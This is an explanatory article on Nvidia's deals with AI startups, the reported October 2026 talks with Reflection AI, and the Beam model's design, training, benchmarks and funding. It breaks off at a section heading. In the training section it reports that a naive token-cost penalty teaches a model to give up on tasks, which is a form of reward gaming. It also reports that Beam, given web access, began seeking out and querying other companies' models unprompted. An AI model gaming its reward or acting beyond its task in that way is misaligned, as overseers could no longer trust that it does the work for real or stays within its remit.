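# Nvidia's move into owning open-weight AI model developers and the Reflection AI talks

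## Chips, open-weight models and the ways to take over a developer

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors developers use to train and run most AI models. Since December 2025 it has made a series of deals with startups, most of which make or distribute models rather than chips. It licensed technology and hired staff from Groq, a chip startup, and from Poolside, a model developer. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. On 10 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, a two-year-old startup that lets anyone download its model.

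### What Nvidia sells and who buys it

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which means doing the same simple arithmetic on millions of pixels at once. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, need similar computation. Nearly all their work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip that does thousands of multiplications in parallel is far faster at this than an ordinary processor. Chip demand comes both from training (the long computation that produces a model) and from inference (running the finished model to answer requests). Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia does not report the two separately, so nobody outside the company knows the exact balance.

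Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms to manufacture them. Increasingly, it sells whole machines. Its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a cabinet-sized rack that links 72 GPUs so that they work almost like one very large chip. A cloud company choosing such a rack has to consider networking, memory, power and cooling as well as GPU speed, and Nvidia also sells a good part of the equipment for these. In the quarter to April 2026, networking equipment brought in $14.8 billion of its $75.2 billion in data-centre revenue, about a fifth. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, runs only on Nvidia hardware. Programmers have written AI software on it for well over a decade, and a customer who moves to another chip has to redo some of that work.

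Lack of money is unlikely to stop Nvidia from buying a startup. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, slightly more than double that of a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion, or 93%. The other $8.2 billion or so came from what the company calls Edge Computing, which covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, and its net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion. At that rate, the $12.9 billion price of Hugging Face is about 18 days' profit.

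In May, Nvidia (2026) began sorting its data-centre customers into two groups. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds, which rent out computing of every kind (such as Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure), and the largest consumer internet companies, a description that fits Meta. All other customers go into ACIE, which stands for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. The AI clouds, which the trade press calls neoclouds, are younger firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out GPUs.

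In the October quarter the hyperscale group bought $60.1 billion of equipment and the rest bought $47.5 billion, according to Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. For the quarter before, Chen (2026), in *Chart*, gave $48.7 billion and $40.3 billion. Hyperscale purchases therefore grew about 23% in three months, and the rest grew about 18%. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, attributes the gap to Nvidia's tighter financing terms for neoclouds. That may be right, but one quarter is weak evidence for it. The hyperscale companies, Nvidia's biggest customers, also design their own AI chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia.

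AI labs are harder to find in these figures because they often rent. The results announcement, in the longer text of TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, describes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, getting more Nvidia capacity "through cloud providers". When a public cloud buys a GPU and rents it to Anthropic, Nvidia books a hyperscale sale. Reflection also rents, from the rocket company SpaceX, which now runs large AI data centres. Nvidia's customer split therefore records who paid for the hardware, not necessarily whose models run on it.

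### Open-weight and closed models

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. When a user types a question, software turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one layer after another, and calculates a probability for each word fragment that might come next. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts them a tiny amount at a time, over trillions of word fragments, until the predictions are good. Later rounds of training adjust them further for particular work, such as writing code.

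The chips, the data and the researchers' salaries go into producing that file, but anyone who has it can copy it like any other file. Reflection's model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, though its training data and code may stay private. Users can reach a **closed model** only through its developer's service or a partner's. The Chinese model families DeepSeek and Kimi are open-weight, while Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. A closed model can still run on a customer's premises. Google has previewed Gemini on a version of its cloud that it can install in a client's own building, but the client still has to go through Google's service and has no right to take the weights elsewhere.

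A user who has a model's weights can keep private data on their own machines, fine-tune the model (train it a little more on their own material) and keep using the same version for as long as they like. But the developer cannot see what people do with the copies, fix flaws in them or take them back, and it collects no fee when somebody else runs them.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", although people often use the two interchangeably. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it. Nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone, because that also requires the training data and code. The licence may carry conditions too. Meta's Llama licence, for example, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

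Developers that give away their models' weights make money mostly by selling related products and services. Customers can download the weights for free but still have to pay for the hardware and staff to run them. Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs hold under 300 gigabytes of memory each, so a model the size of Beam needs several of them linked together, plus people who know how to run them efficiently. Many customers would rather pay someone else to do this, so the developer can host the model itself and charge by the amount of text processed. But any cloud company can offer the same weights without having paid to train them, which pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing.

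Support and custom work are harder to copy. A bank might pay the developer to fine-tune a model on the bank's own code, install it on the bank's servers and provide support when it breaks. Red Hat built a similar business on Linux, the free operating system, and IBM bought it for about $34 billion in 2019. Government work is similar, with the added attraction that an agency with secret data can run the model on a network with no outside connection. Political support can also help. The Trump administration hopes that Reflection will rival cheap Chinese open models, according to the Financial Times report summarised in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). Some developers also hedge by keeping some models closed. The French company Mistral has released the weights of some models and sold others only as a service.

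This income may not cover a developer's costs. Reflection's contract with SpaceX costs it $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year, before researchers' salaries. Red Hat, which never had to rent a supercomputer, needed about 25 years to reach yearly revenue of around $3 billion. An open-weight developer at the frontier probably needs wealthy backers for years, and a chipmaker is an obvious candidate.

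### Four forms of deal

A large company can tie itself to a startup in several ways. These differ in what the company gets, who runs the startup afterwards and whether the deal goes through merger review, in which a competition authority examines a takeover, often before it can close.

The loosest tie is a **supply contract**. The startup agrees to buy or rent chips or computing power for a set period, and the supplier gets predictable income. Reflection has two such contracts (Riley, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*). Its contract with SpaceX, signed in June 2026, runs through 2029 and is worth up to $6.3 billion, or about $150 million a month for 42 months. Its contract with Nebius is for $1 billion of capacity. The startup's founders and shareholders stay in control, but a company that needs one supplier's machines to train its next model has to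 stay on good terms with that supplier. Merger review normally does not apply, because nobody acquires shares or a business. General competition law still applies, for instance if the contract forbids the startup to use anyone else's chips.

A **minority stake** is a shareholding too small to control the company. The investor shares in any later gain, usually gets some inside information about how the business is doing, and sometimes gets a board seat or the right to block certain decisions, such as a sale to a competitor. Nvidia already has a minority stake in Reflection, having led a $2 billion funding round in October 2025 and invested $800 million altogether. Regulators can review such investments, but the review is often light. In the United States, a big enough purchase of voting shares can require a filing with the authorities even when it falls well short of control, though there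 is an exemption for passive investors who hold 10% or less.

In a **licence-and-hire deal**, the buyer pays to license the startup's technology and hires its leaders and much of its staff, but does not buy the company. The press often calls this an "acqui-hire", an older word for buying a small firm just to get its employees. When Nvidia made its deal with Groq, the founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and other senior executives moved to Nvidia, while Groq carried on with its cloud business. The old shareholders formally still control what remains, but the people who would have built the next product now work for the buyer.

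Such a deal usually escapes merger review because no company changes ownership, and the Financial Times said the structure would likely spare Nvidia a lengthy review over Reflection. This is still unsettled, because the US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid review.

The licence part of the deal looks odd when the startup publishes its weights, because Nvidia can already download Beam like anyone else. Nvidia would be paying for whatever Reflection has kept private (training data, code, failed experiments, unreleased models) and for the people who know how to train the next model, who are probably worth more than any of that.

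In a **full purchase**, the buyer gets the whole company, including its name, customers, contracts and debts, and appoints the management. If the company develops open-weight models, the buyer also decides whether to release the next model's weights, but it can do nothing about copies people have already downloaded. Merger review usually applies to a purchase of any size, and the two companies must operate separately until the deal closes. Hugging Face is the only full purchase among the Nvidia deals covered here. Nvidia announced it in September and still described it as an agreement to acquire in its mid-November results.

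A buyer can combine these forms or move from one to another. In one version of the Reflection deal that Riley describes, Nvidia would take a larger stake and supply more chips and computing power. That would tie the startup closely to Nvidia without a takeover or a licence.

| Date | Target | Form | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Groq | Licence-and-hire deal | $20 billion |
| 3 September 2026 | Hugging Face | Full purchase (agreed) | $12.9 billion |
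| By October 2026 | Poolside | Licence-and-hire deal | — |
| 10 October 2026 (report of talks) | Reflection AI | Undecided: full purchase, larger minority stake or licence-and-hire deal | None agreed |

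## Reflection AI and its Beam model

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection AI in 2024. Laskin is chief executive and Antonoglou is chief technology officer. They started with coding agents, programs that carry out programming jobs with little supervision, and planned to train them by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, software grades the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Programming suits this method well because a computer can often grade an attempt just by running the code.

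Reflection's first product, Asimov, came out in 2025 and helped engineers understand existing code. According to the summary of Chowdhery's talk *RL for Autonomous Coding*, several agents searched a company's code, design documents and team discussions, and another agent combined what they found. At launch, Asimov ran on other companies' models, which is awkward for a startup because a supplier can raise its prices or release a rival tool.

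During 2025 Reflection widened its aim from coding to general-purpose agents, built its own system for training large models and decided to publish the weights. TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025) summarises how Laskin explained the plan that October. Reflection would make money by selling services and customisation tools to companies that want a cheap model to run on their own data but whose compliance rules keep them from using Chinese ones. Laskin also expected an advantage from advanced chips that Chinese developers cannot get.

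In May 2026 Reflection agreed to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026), about five months before it unveiled a model of its own. It also belongs to the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies working with Nvidia on open-weight models. In South Korea, it is working with the retail group Shinsegae to build a data centre and a Korean-language model. Beam would need a good deal of extra training to work well in Korean, because only 5% of the text in its main training run came from non-English web pages.

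### Funding and valuation

The $2 billion round that Nvidia led in October 2025 valued Reflection at $8 billion, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*. The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed, Singapore's state fund GIC and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. Nvidia's $800 million bought about 10% of the company if the $8 billion included the new money, or about 8% if it did not.

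In the next round, investors valued Reflection at $25 billion pre-money, or before their investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch dates the round to March 2026, while the newsletter Turing Post describes the valuation as confirmed in April. It seems most likely that investors agreed terms in March and confirmation followed a few weeks later. A takeover price would naturally be compared with the valuation after the investment, which is $25 billion plus the amount raised, but that amount is still unclear.

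On paper, the round made Nvidia's $800 million stake worth between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Reflection still had not released a model. It had about 230 employees by July, so investors were valuing it at over $100 million per employee, largely because of the founders' record and the prospect of an American rival to DeepSeek.

### The computing contracts

Reflection needs so much money mainly because it rents so many chips. Its contract with SpaceX covers machines in the Colossus 2 data centre that use Nvidia's GB300, the processor system on which Reflection trained Beam. After a ramp-up period, Reflection pays $150 million a month from 1 July 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The 42 payments due by the end of 2029 make up the full $6.3 billion.

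Reflection may never pay all of it. According to FutureSearch, either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any moment is closer to three months' rent, or $450 million. The clause also means SpaceX could take the machines back at fairly short notice, either to develop its own Grok models or to rent them to a tenant who would pay more.

The Nebius contract, which Reflection signed on 14 July, brings the total to about $7.3 billion. The whole $2 billion from October 2025 would pay the SpaceX rent for 13 months.

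Some of this money came from Nvidia and returns to it. Nvidia bought shares in Reflection, Reflection pays rent to SpaceX, and SpaceX bought the chips from Nvidia. This is a form of **circular financing**, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, though here the money passes through SpaceX. The worry is that chip sales look healthier than they are if the seller is funding the demand.

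In Reflection's case the loop is small and fairly loose. Nvidia's $800 million would cover a little over five months of the SpaceX rent, or about 13% of the full contract, so most of the rent has to come from other investors or from customers. The investment is also less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter. SpaceX could also have rented the same machines to somebody else. The loop would tighten if Nvidia invested several billion dollars more and Reflection spent it on GPUs.

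### How Beam works

Beam is a **mixture-of-experts** model, which means that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token (a word or word fragment) passes through only a few of them. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token.

Beam has 52 layers, and 49 of them each have their own set of 256 experts and a small component called a router. When a token reaches one of these layers, the router scores every expert and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs, giving more weight to those from higher-scoring experts. The division of labour among the experts develops during training, without anyone assigning them subjects such as chemistry or French, and is often hard to interpret.

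The dimensions in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by Reflection's own team, imply that nearly all of the model's parameters are in its experts. Each expert consists of three grids of 5,120 by 2,560 numbers, or about 39 million parameters. The model has 256 × 49 experts, for a total of 493 billion parameters. Each token uses only 8 × 49 experts, or 15.4 billion parameters. The parts that every token goes through, such as the attention mechanism that draws on earlier text, add about 8 billion. The model therefore has 23.4 billion **active parameters** out of a total of 501.3 billion.

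Arithmetic per token depends mainly on the active parameters, so Beam needs roughly as much as a dense model with 23 billion parameters. But it needs memory for all 501 billion, because the next token may go to any of the experts. Operators can shrink the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Beam takes about 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 250 at four bits. In Reflection's test, the four-bit version on four GPUs produced at least 3.7 times as much text per GPU as the 16-bit version on eight, at a comparable speed for each user.

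That four-bit format, NVFP4, is Nvidia's own, and Nvidia's hardware also influenced the size of Beam's attention blocks. Early versions used blocks of size 256, but when Reflection moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its engineers found that a key piece of software gave wrong results at that size. They switched to 128, which more software supported and which did not reduce quality in their experiments. Anybody can adapt Beam to another company's chips, but it will probably run best on Nvidia's for some time.

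### Training

Reflection first trained Beam to predict text on 23.8 trillion tokens, counting repeats, using 6,144 GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days. Code and English web pages each made up 35% of the tokens, and science and mathematics made up 24%. The engineers tested each change to the training recipe on a series of much smaller models and kept it only if it reliably achieved the same result with less computation. A second phase taught Beam to handle longer documents, up to a million tokens at a time.

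The training run had more interruptions than the launch publicity suggested. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, relayed the company's claim of practically zero downtime. In the technical report, Reflection counts 103 restarts during the 21.9-day run and says 77% of the time went into work it kept. That figure rose to 92% in the last fifth of the run, after fixes.

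Reinforcement learning then took about four weeks on some 10,500 GPUs, or around 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million of the first phase. About four in five of the GPUs generated attempts at tasks, while the rest updated the model. Beam made over 100 million attempts, many of them in sandboxes, which are disposable virtual computers where it could run code without damaging anything.

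Reflection rewarded Beam for correct solutions and penalised it for using more tokens than it needed, since every token costs money to generate. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Antonoglou said that if a team applies the penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up uses the fewest tokens. Reflection addressed this with a very large amount of practice, which Antonoglou said teaches a model to be both correct and brief.

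Some of the results were unplanned. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* that Beam's web-browsing scores rose during a phase with no browsing tasks. Given web access, Beam also began to look for other companies' language models and question them. Reflection also says Beam's scores were still rising with more computing when the run ended. If that holds for the next model, Reflection's main shortage is GPUs, which Nvidia is unusually well placed to supply.

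### Release, licence and safety tests

Reflection previewed Beam on 5 October 2026. Only a select group from a waiting list had access when the Financial Times reported the talks with Nvidia on 10 October. Reflection published the weights on 16 October on Hugging Face, which Nvidia had agreed to buy the month before.

Reflection released Beam under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying. Muse Spark Open, which Meta had released a day earlier, has a much stricter licence. Companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement with Meta before they can sell access to it, and products built on it must display the model's name. Reflection kept Beam's training data private but published fine-tuning recipes and a small "drafter" model. The drafter guesses the next few tokens and Beam checks them all at once, which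 makes Beam write roughly two to three times as fast.

Marshall reported that Reflection had not yet set a price for its own hosted version of Beam, which was free during a public test. Partners such as the hosting company Baseten set their own prices. Reflection was therefore earning little or no income from hosting Beam when the model came out.

To make Beam safer, Reflection trained a separate model to handle harmful requests, then trained Beam to imitate both that model and the models that were good at tasks. On the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

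Reflection also rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam adds no material danger compared with similar open-weight models. If those models are already dangerous, Beam can be just as dangerous and still get this rating. Two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, also ran tests. But anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune Beam to weaken its refusals, so the refusal rates apply only to the version Reflection released.

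### How Beam compares

The scores below come from *Beam Model Technical Report*. Terminal-Bench covers command-line tasks, DeepSWE covers substantial software-engineering tasks, and AutomationBench covers office work across several applications. The other three are sets of questions on graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), research physics (CritPt), and a range of academic subjects (Humanity's Last Exam).

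| | Beam | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 501bn | 550bn | 744bn | 2,800bn | 748bn |
| Active parameters | 23bn | 55bn | 40bn | 104bn | 16bn |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1% | 56.4% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 43.3% | — | 44.0% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| AutomationBench | 39.3% | — | 26.2% | 46.7% | 54.8% |
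| GPQA Diamond | 90.6% | 87% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 90.9% |
| CritPt | 16.3% | 3.1% | 20.9% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 36.0% | 26.7% | 40.5% | 46.9% | 39.1% |

Beam is about level with GLM 5.2 in coding and well behind Kimi K3 and DeepSeek. It trails DeepSeek by 31 points on DeepSWE, a gap far too large to be noise. Reflection's preview gave Beam 44.4% on that test, just above GLM 5.2 instead of just below it, but a difference that small probably means nothing. Z.ai had already replaced GLM 5.2 with GLM 5.3, which scored 61%.

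Nvidia may be most interested in the comparison with Nemotron 3 Ultra, its own open-weight model. Beam beats Nemotron on every test in the table for which both have a score, with fewer than half the active parameters. Nemotron is slightly ahead on some tests outside the table, including one on following instructions. Reflection had about 230 people and was releasing its first model.

Reflection's main selling point for Beam is the low cost of a finished task. Reflection estimates that Beam matches GLM 5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the computing. It calculates computing as twice the number of active parameters multiplied by the average number of tokens generated. GLM has 1.7 times as many active parameters as Beam, so it must also have generated about twice as many tokens. As Pogorelec points out, the formula leaves out prompt processing and the overhead of running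 the service, so a customer's actual saving could be quite different.

DeepSeek has fewer active parameters than Beam, so by Reflection's formula it would use more computing than Beam only if it generated nearly 50% more tokens per task. Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but Reflection left DeepSeek out of its efficiency chart. DeepSeek also scores much higher on the coding tests, so on these numbers a buyer with no objection to a Chinese model has little reason to choose Beam.

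The best independent evidence comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which said early on that Beam appeared to use unusually few tokens for its level of ability. That level is modest. FutureSearch reported that Beam scored 30 on the firm's Intelligence Index, tenth among open-weight models. After the index moved to version 5, FutureSearch gave Beam's score as about 17.7, against 46.5 for the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The fall probably reflects the new scale, since Beam's weights had not changed. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored about 30.6, which is more awkward for an "American DeepSeek".

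Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives coding, knowledge work, science and general ability a quarter of the index each, so the index may somewhat understate how useful a model built for coding and agents is to a programmer. Reflection published no comparison with closed models, but the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI rank above Kimi on the index, and therefore far above Beam.

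## The October 2026 talks between Nvidia and Reflection AI

The Financial Times first reported on Saturday 10 October 2026 that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter. Other possible deals included a licence-and-hire deal and a supply of more chips. The talks were at an early stage and might produce an agreement in the coming weeks or fall apart.

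According to Constantin, Bloomberg's own source said Nvidia was in talks to increase its investment in Reflection or offer it computing power, and that the two sides had not agreed on terms. In Constantin's account, the source did not mention a purchase.

The evidence for a possible takeover is therefore limited, despite the many headlines. Two news organisations had sources for early talks of some kind, but only the Financial Times had sources for a purchase, and most other outlets were repeating its story. Reuters said in *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. Bloomberg's source may have known about only part of the talks, or may have wanted to play down a takeover. A purchase may also have been the least advanced option.

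Neither company responded to Reuters on the Saturday, outside business hours. Reuters reported that by Sunday Reflection had declined to comment and Nvidia still had not responded. Companies usually decline to discuss deal talks, so their responses are weak evidence of whether the reports are accurate.

The two companies already had close ties. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the newsletter writer Parekh in *AI*, Laskin was looking for a large backer in 2025, and the venture capital firm Sequoia arranged a meeting with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Laskin knew that Huang wanted to support American open-source models and ensure they ran on Nvidia chips. NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* records that a Reflection co-founder joined a panel at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. By then Nvidia was both a shareholder in Reflection and the maker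 of the chips it rented, and two of the reported options would only expand those roles.

### What Reflection might cost

The October reports gave no price, so any figure is an inference from earlier funding rounds. The obvious one to start from is the spring 2026 round. On 25 March, Khanna, writing for Reuters, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Reflection was in talks to raise $2.5 billion at a $25 billion valuation. Laskin later described the $25 billion as pre-money, so Reflection was worth $27.5 billion after the round if investors put in the full $2.5 billion.

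It is unclear whether Reflection AI closed the funding round that Laskin discussed on CNBC in April. In their accounts of the interview, Riley wrote that the round had closed, while Reuters wrote that Reflection was still raising the money. If the round later stalled, the last price investors paid was in the October 2025 round, which valued the company at $8 billion. Nvidia could then argue for a price well below $25 billion.

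If the round closed in full and Nvidia bought no shares in it, the new shares would have diluted Nvidia's stake to between 7% and 9%. Buying the rest at the same valuation would cost Nvidia about $25 billion, which is roughly twice the price of Hugging Face and about five weeks of Nvidia's profit at its October-quarter rate.

Buyers often pay more than the latest valuation to persuade shareholders to sell. A premium of 20% to 40%, which is common in takeovers of listed companies, would value all of Reflection at $33 billion to $38.5 billion. But there are also reasons to expect a lower price. Investors agreed to the $25 billion before Reflection had released a model, and Beam has since turned out to be well behind the best Chinese open-weight models.

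### A full purchase

If Nvidia bought all of Reflection, it would get the company's staff, training data, unreleased work, US government agreements and South Korean project. It would also control future releases, but it could not withdraw Beam, because the Apache licence is irrevocable.

The other shareholders would sell their shares. At $27.5 billion, those who invested in October 2025 would get back two and a half to about three times their money, depending on whether the $8 billion valuation included the new investment. Those who invested in 2026 would only break even.

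The 2026 investors probably have some protection against a lower price. Venture capital investors often have a **liquidation preference**, which lets them take back what they invested before other shareholders divide the rest. If Nvidia paid $20 billion, investors who had put in $2.5 billion for about 9% of the company would get $1.8 billion if the money were divided by ownership. With a standard preference, they could take the full $2.5 billion, leaving $17.5 billion for everyone else. Reflection's actual terms are private, but with terms like these, a price below $27.5 billion would hurt the founders and employees more than the newest investors.

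Reflection would become an Nvidia subsidiary and would normally keep its SpaceX contract, so Nvidia would be renting machines built around its own chips. Either side could still end the contract with 90 days' notice, but Nvidia would then need somewhere else to train the next model. SpaceX might not want to host an Nvidia subsidiary whose models compete with Grok, but if it ended the contract it would lose the rent and might annoy Nvidia, its chip supplier. It would probably let Reflection stay unless it needed the machines itself.

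Merger review is the main obstacle. In *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal*, Mark (2026) asked whether regulators would allow a purchase "after Arm". Arm designs the basic circuits that many other companies build into their chips. Nvidia tried to buy it but gave up in 2022 after an 18-month review. Many parts of the chip industry that depended on Arm's technology opposed the deal (Sisco and Nellis, *Nvidia Disarmed*).

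Reflection is a much less worrying target in that respect because few companies depend on it, and rivals can keep using Beam whoever owns its developer. A regulator would more likely worry about the combination of Reflection, Hugging Face and Nvidia's own models, especially as Nvidia still had not completed the Hugging Face purchase in mid-November.

A long review could hurt both companies even if it ended in approval. Eighteen months of SpaceX rent comes to $2.7 billion, more than Reflection was trying to raise in the spring, so Reflection would probably need extra financing. Nvidia could not merge Reflection's researchers into its own team during the review, and Beam would be badly out of date by the end.

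### A licence-and-hire deal

A licence-and-hire deal would get Nvidia most of what it could not download, and much sooner than buying the company would. By the technology site Gear Live's count, Nvidia has made three such deals, with Groq, Poolside and the chip startup Enfabrica, without triggering the review that an ordinary acquisition would have faced. The Justice Department's inquiry into the Groq deal has made this route riskier, though, and lawyers for both sides would have to consider how a fourth such deal would look to regulators.

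How much Reflection would change depends on whether its founders moved to Nvidia. Groq's chief executive did, while Poolside's founders stayed and told their shareholders that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acqui-hire. If Laskin and Antonoglou left with most of the researchers, the remaining company would have a name, some customers and a model that anyone could copy. It would also need people to build the models it had promised to two government departments. If the founders stayed, they could try to hire a new team, but they would be competing for researchers with Nvidia, which would have just taken their old one.

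Nvidia would pay Reflection itself rather than its shareholders, who would keep their shares and wait for the company to pass the money on. Poolside, for instance, plans to distribute its $6 billion to investors by the end of 2027, according to Gear Live. Nvidia is a shareholder in Reflection, so it would get some of its fee back when Reflection distributes the money.

The Poolside deal gives a rough idea of a possible fee. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a licence, half the $12 billion at which its separate investment valued Poolside before the new money. The same ratio applied to Reflection's $25 billion valuation would give a fee of $12.5 billion. The comparison is crude because Poolside's investors also kept a company with its founders still in place. Reflection's shareholders would presumably want more if they expected little of the company to remain, perhaps close to what they would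 get from a full sale.

The SpaceX contract would stay with the old company, which would have little use for thousands of GPUs without a research team. Reflection could give notice and pay the last three months' rent, or it could try to transfer the contract to Nvidia if SpaceX agreed. The shareholders would want to settle this before distributing any money. SpaceX could use any vacated machines to train its own models or rent them to one of the many other developers looking for capacity.

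### A larger stake

An investment differs from the first two options in where the money goes. If Nvidia buys new shares, Reflection gets the cash and can spend it on training. Existing shareholders receive nothing immediately, and their percentage stakes shrink slightly, but the company they own has more cash. Nvidia could also buy shares from existing investors, but that would not help Reflection pay for computing.

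If Nvidia invested another $2.5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $27.5 billion, it would get about 8% of the company. Together with its existing shares, this would give it roughly 15% to 17%. Reflection would stay independent and be better able to pay SpaceX, since the new money would cover nearly 17 months of their contract.

This would be far cheaper than a takeover, but Nvidia would not own Reflection's models or be able to direct its researchers. Nvidia's influence would depend on the terms. A right to veto a sale could be valuable if Nvidia mainly wanted to stop a competitor from buying Reflection.

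A stake of this size would be too large for the passive-investor exemption, so Nvidia might have to file with the US authorities. The initial waiting period is normally 30 days, so the delay would be much shorter than Arm's review unless the authorities asked for more information.

### More chips or computing power

The Financial Times described a supply of chips, while Bloomberg's source spoke of computing power. These may be the same proposal or quite different deals. Reflection rents its machines, so it cannot do much with chips unless somebody provides a building, electricity and cooling. Nvidia might supply the chips to a cloud company that hosts Reflection, or it might rent capacity from a cloud company and let Reflection use it.

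Reflection clearly wants more computing capacity. *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (Constantin, 2026) describes that contract, which was for Nvidia's newest chips, as the company's second large capacity deal in a month. Getting Nvidia's chips sooner could be worth a lot to Reflection, even if it paid full price for them.

If Reflection paid in cash, the other shareholders' stakes would not be diluted. Nvidia could also accept payment in new shares, which would dilute those stakes and make the supply contract partly an investment. Paying in shares could appeal to a startup whose largest bill is for computing. It would also be a more direct form of circular financing than the existing loop through SpaceX.

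More capacity from Nvidia would make Reflection less dependent on SpaceX. Reflection could use both sources to train a larger model, or use Nvidia's capacity to negotiate a lower rent with SpaceX. Nvidia would gain a customer and probably some assurance that Reflection's next model would run well on its hardware, but it would have no claim on the model.

### How commentators read Nvidia's aims

The October stories covered the talks but said little about Nvidia's motives. The argument that Nvidia wants to be more than a chipmaker had already appeared in September, after the Hugging Face announcement. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models*, Kerravala (2026) called the purchase proof that Nvidia was "no longer just a chip company". Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) similarly argued that Nvidia was using its wealth to tighten its hold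 on the software and development tools the AI industry relies on.

Hugging Face is only indirect evidence that Nvidia wants to own models, because most of the models the site distributes belong to others. A Gear Live article about Poolside provides more direct evidence. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it reported that Nvidia's stated goal was to build one of the most capable open-weight models in the world. Reflection's researchers could clearly help with that.

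The Reflection talks fit this explanation if Nvidia was seriously considering a purchase or a licence-and-hire deal, but less well if Bloomberg's source gave the more complete account. With more investment and computing power, Reflection could build models that run on Nvidia chips, which is what Laskin understood Huang to want when they met, without Nvidia owning the company. The talks alone are weak evidence for either view until it is clear which option the companies prefer.

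### The position in early December

As of 5 December 2026, eight weeks after the Financial Times story, there were no reports of a signed deal, a new funding round or a denial from either company. Mark's post of 30 November only repeats the October news and links to a Bloomberg story from 12 October. Mark also stressed that nothing was confirmed.

The Financial Times' sources had thought a deal was possible in the "coming weeks", but two months had passed without an announcement. The talks may have ended, or they may just have been slow. This silence is stronger evidence against a signed purchase than against a smaller agreement. Nvidia announced the Hugging Face purchase on the day it confirmed the deal and would almost certainly announce one twice as large, but it might not publicise a supply contract or a modest investment for some time.

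By the end of December, Reflection will owe SpaceX $900 million for the first six months at the full rate, nearly half of what it raised in October 2025. If the $2.5 billion round closed, Reflection can probably afford to wait for better terms. If not, it needs a deal with somebody fairly soon, and Nvidia can bargain harder.

Nvidia, meanwhile, has kept releasing its own models without waiting for Reflection's researchers. Martindale (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, that the launches included Nemotron 4 Super.

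## Groq and Poolside, where Nvidia licensed technology and hired staff

Nvidia's deals with Groq and Poolside are the best guide to what a licence-and-hire deal with Reflection might look like. Poolside is the closer precedent because it trains models, as Reflection does, whereas Groq made chips and competed with Nvidia. Nvidia had already made this kind of deal in September 2025 with a smaller company, the networking-chip startup Enfabrica, for about $900 million, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*.

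### What Groq made

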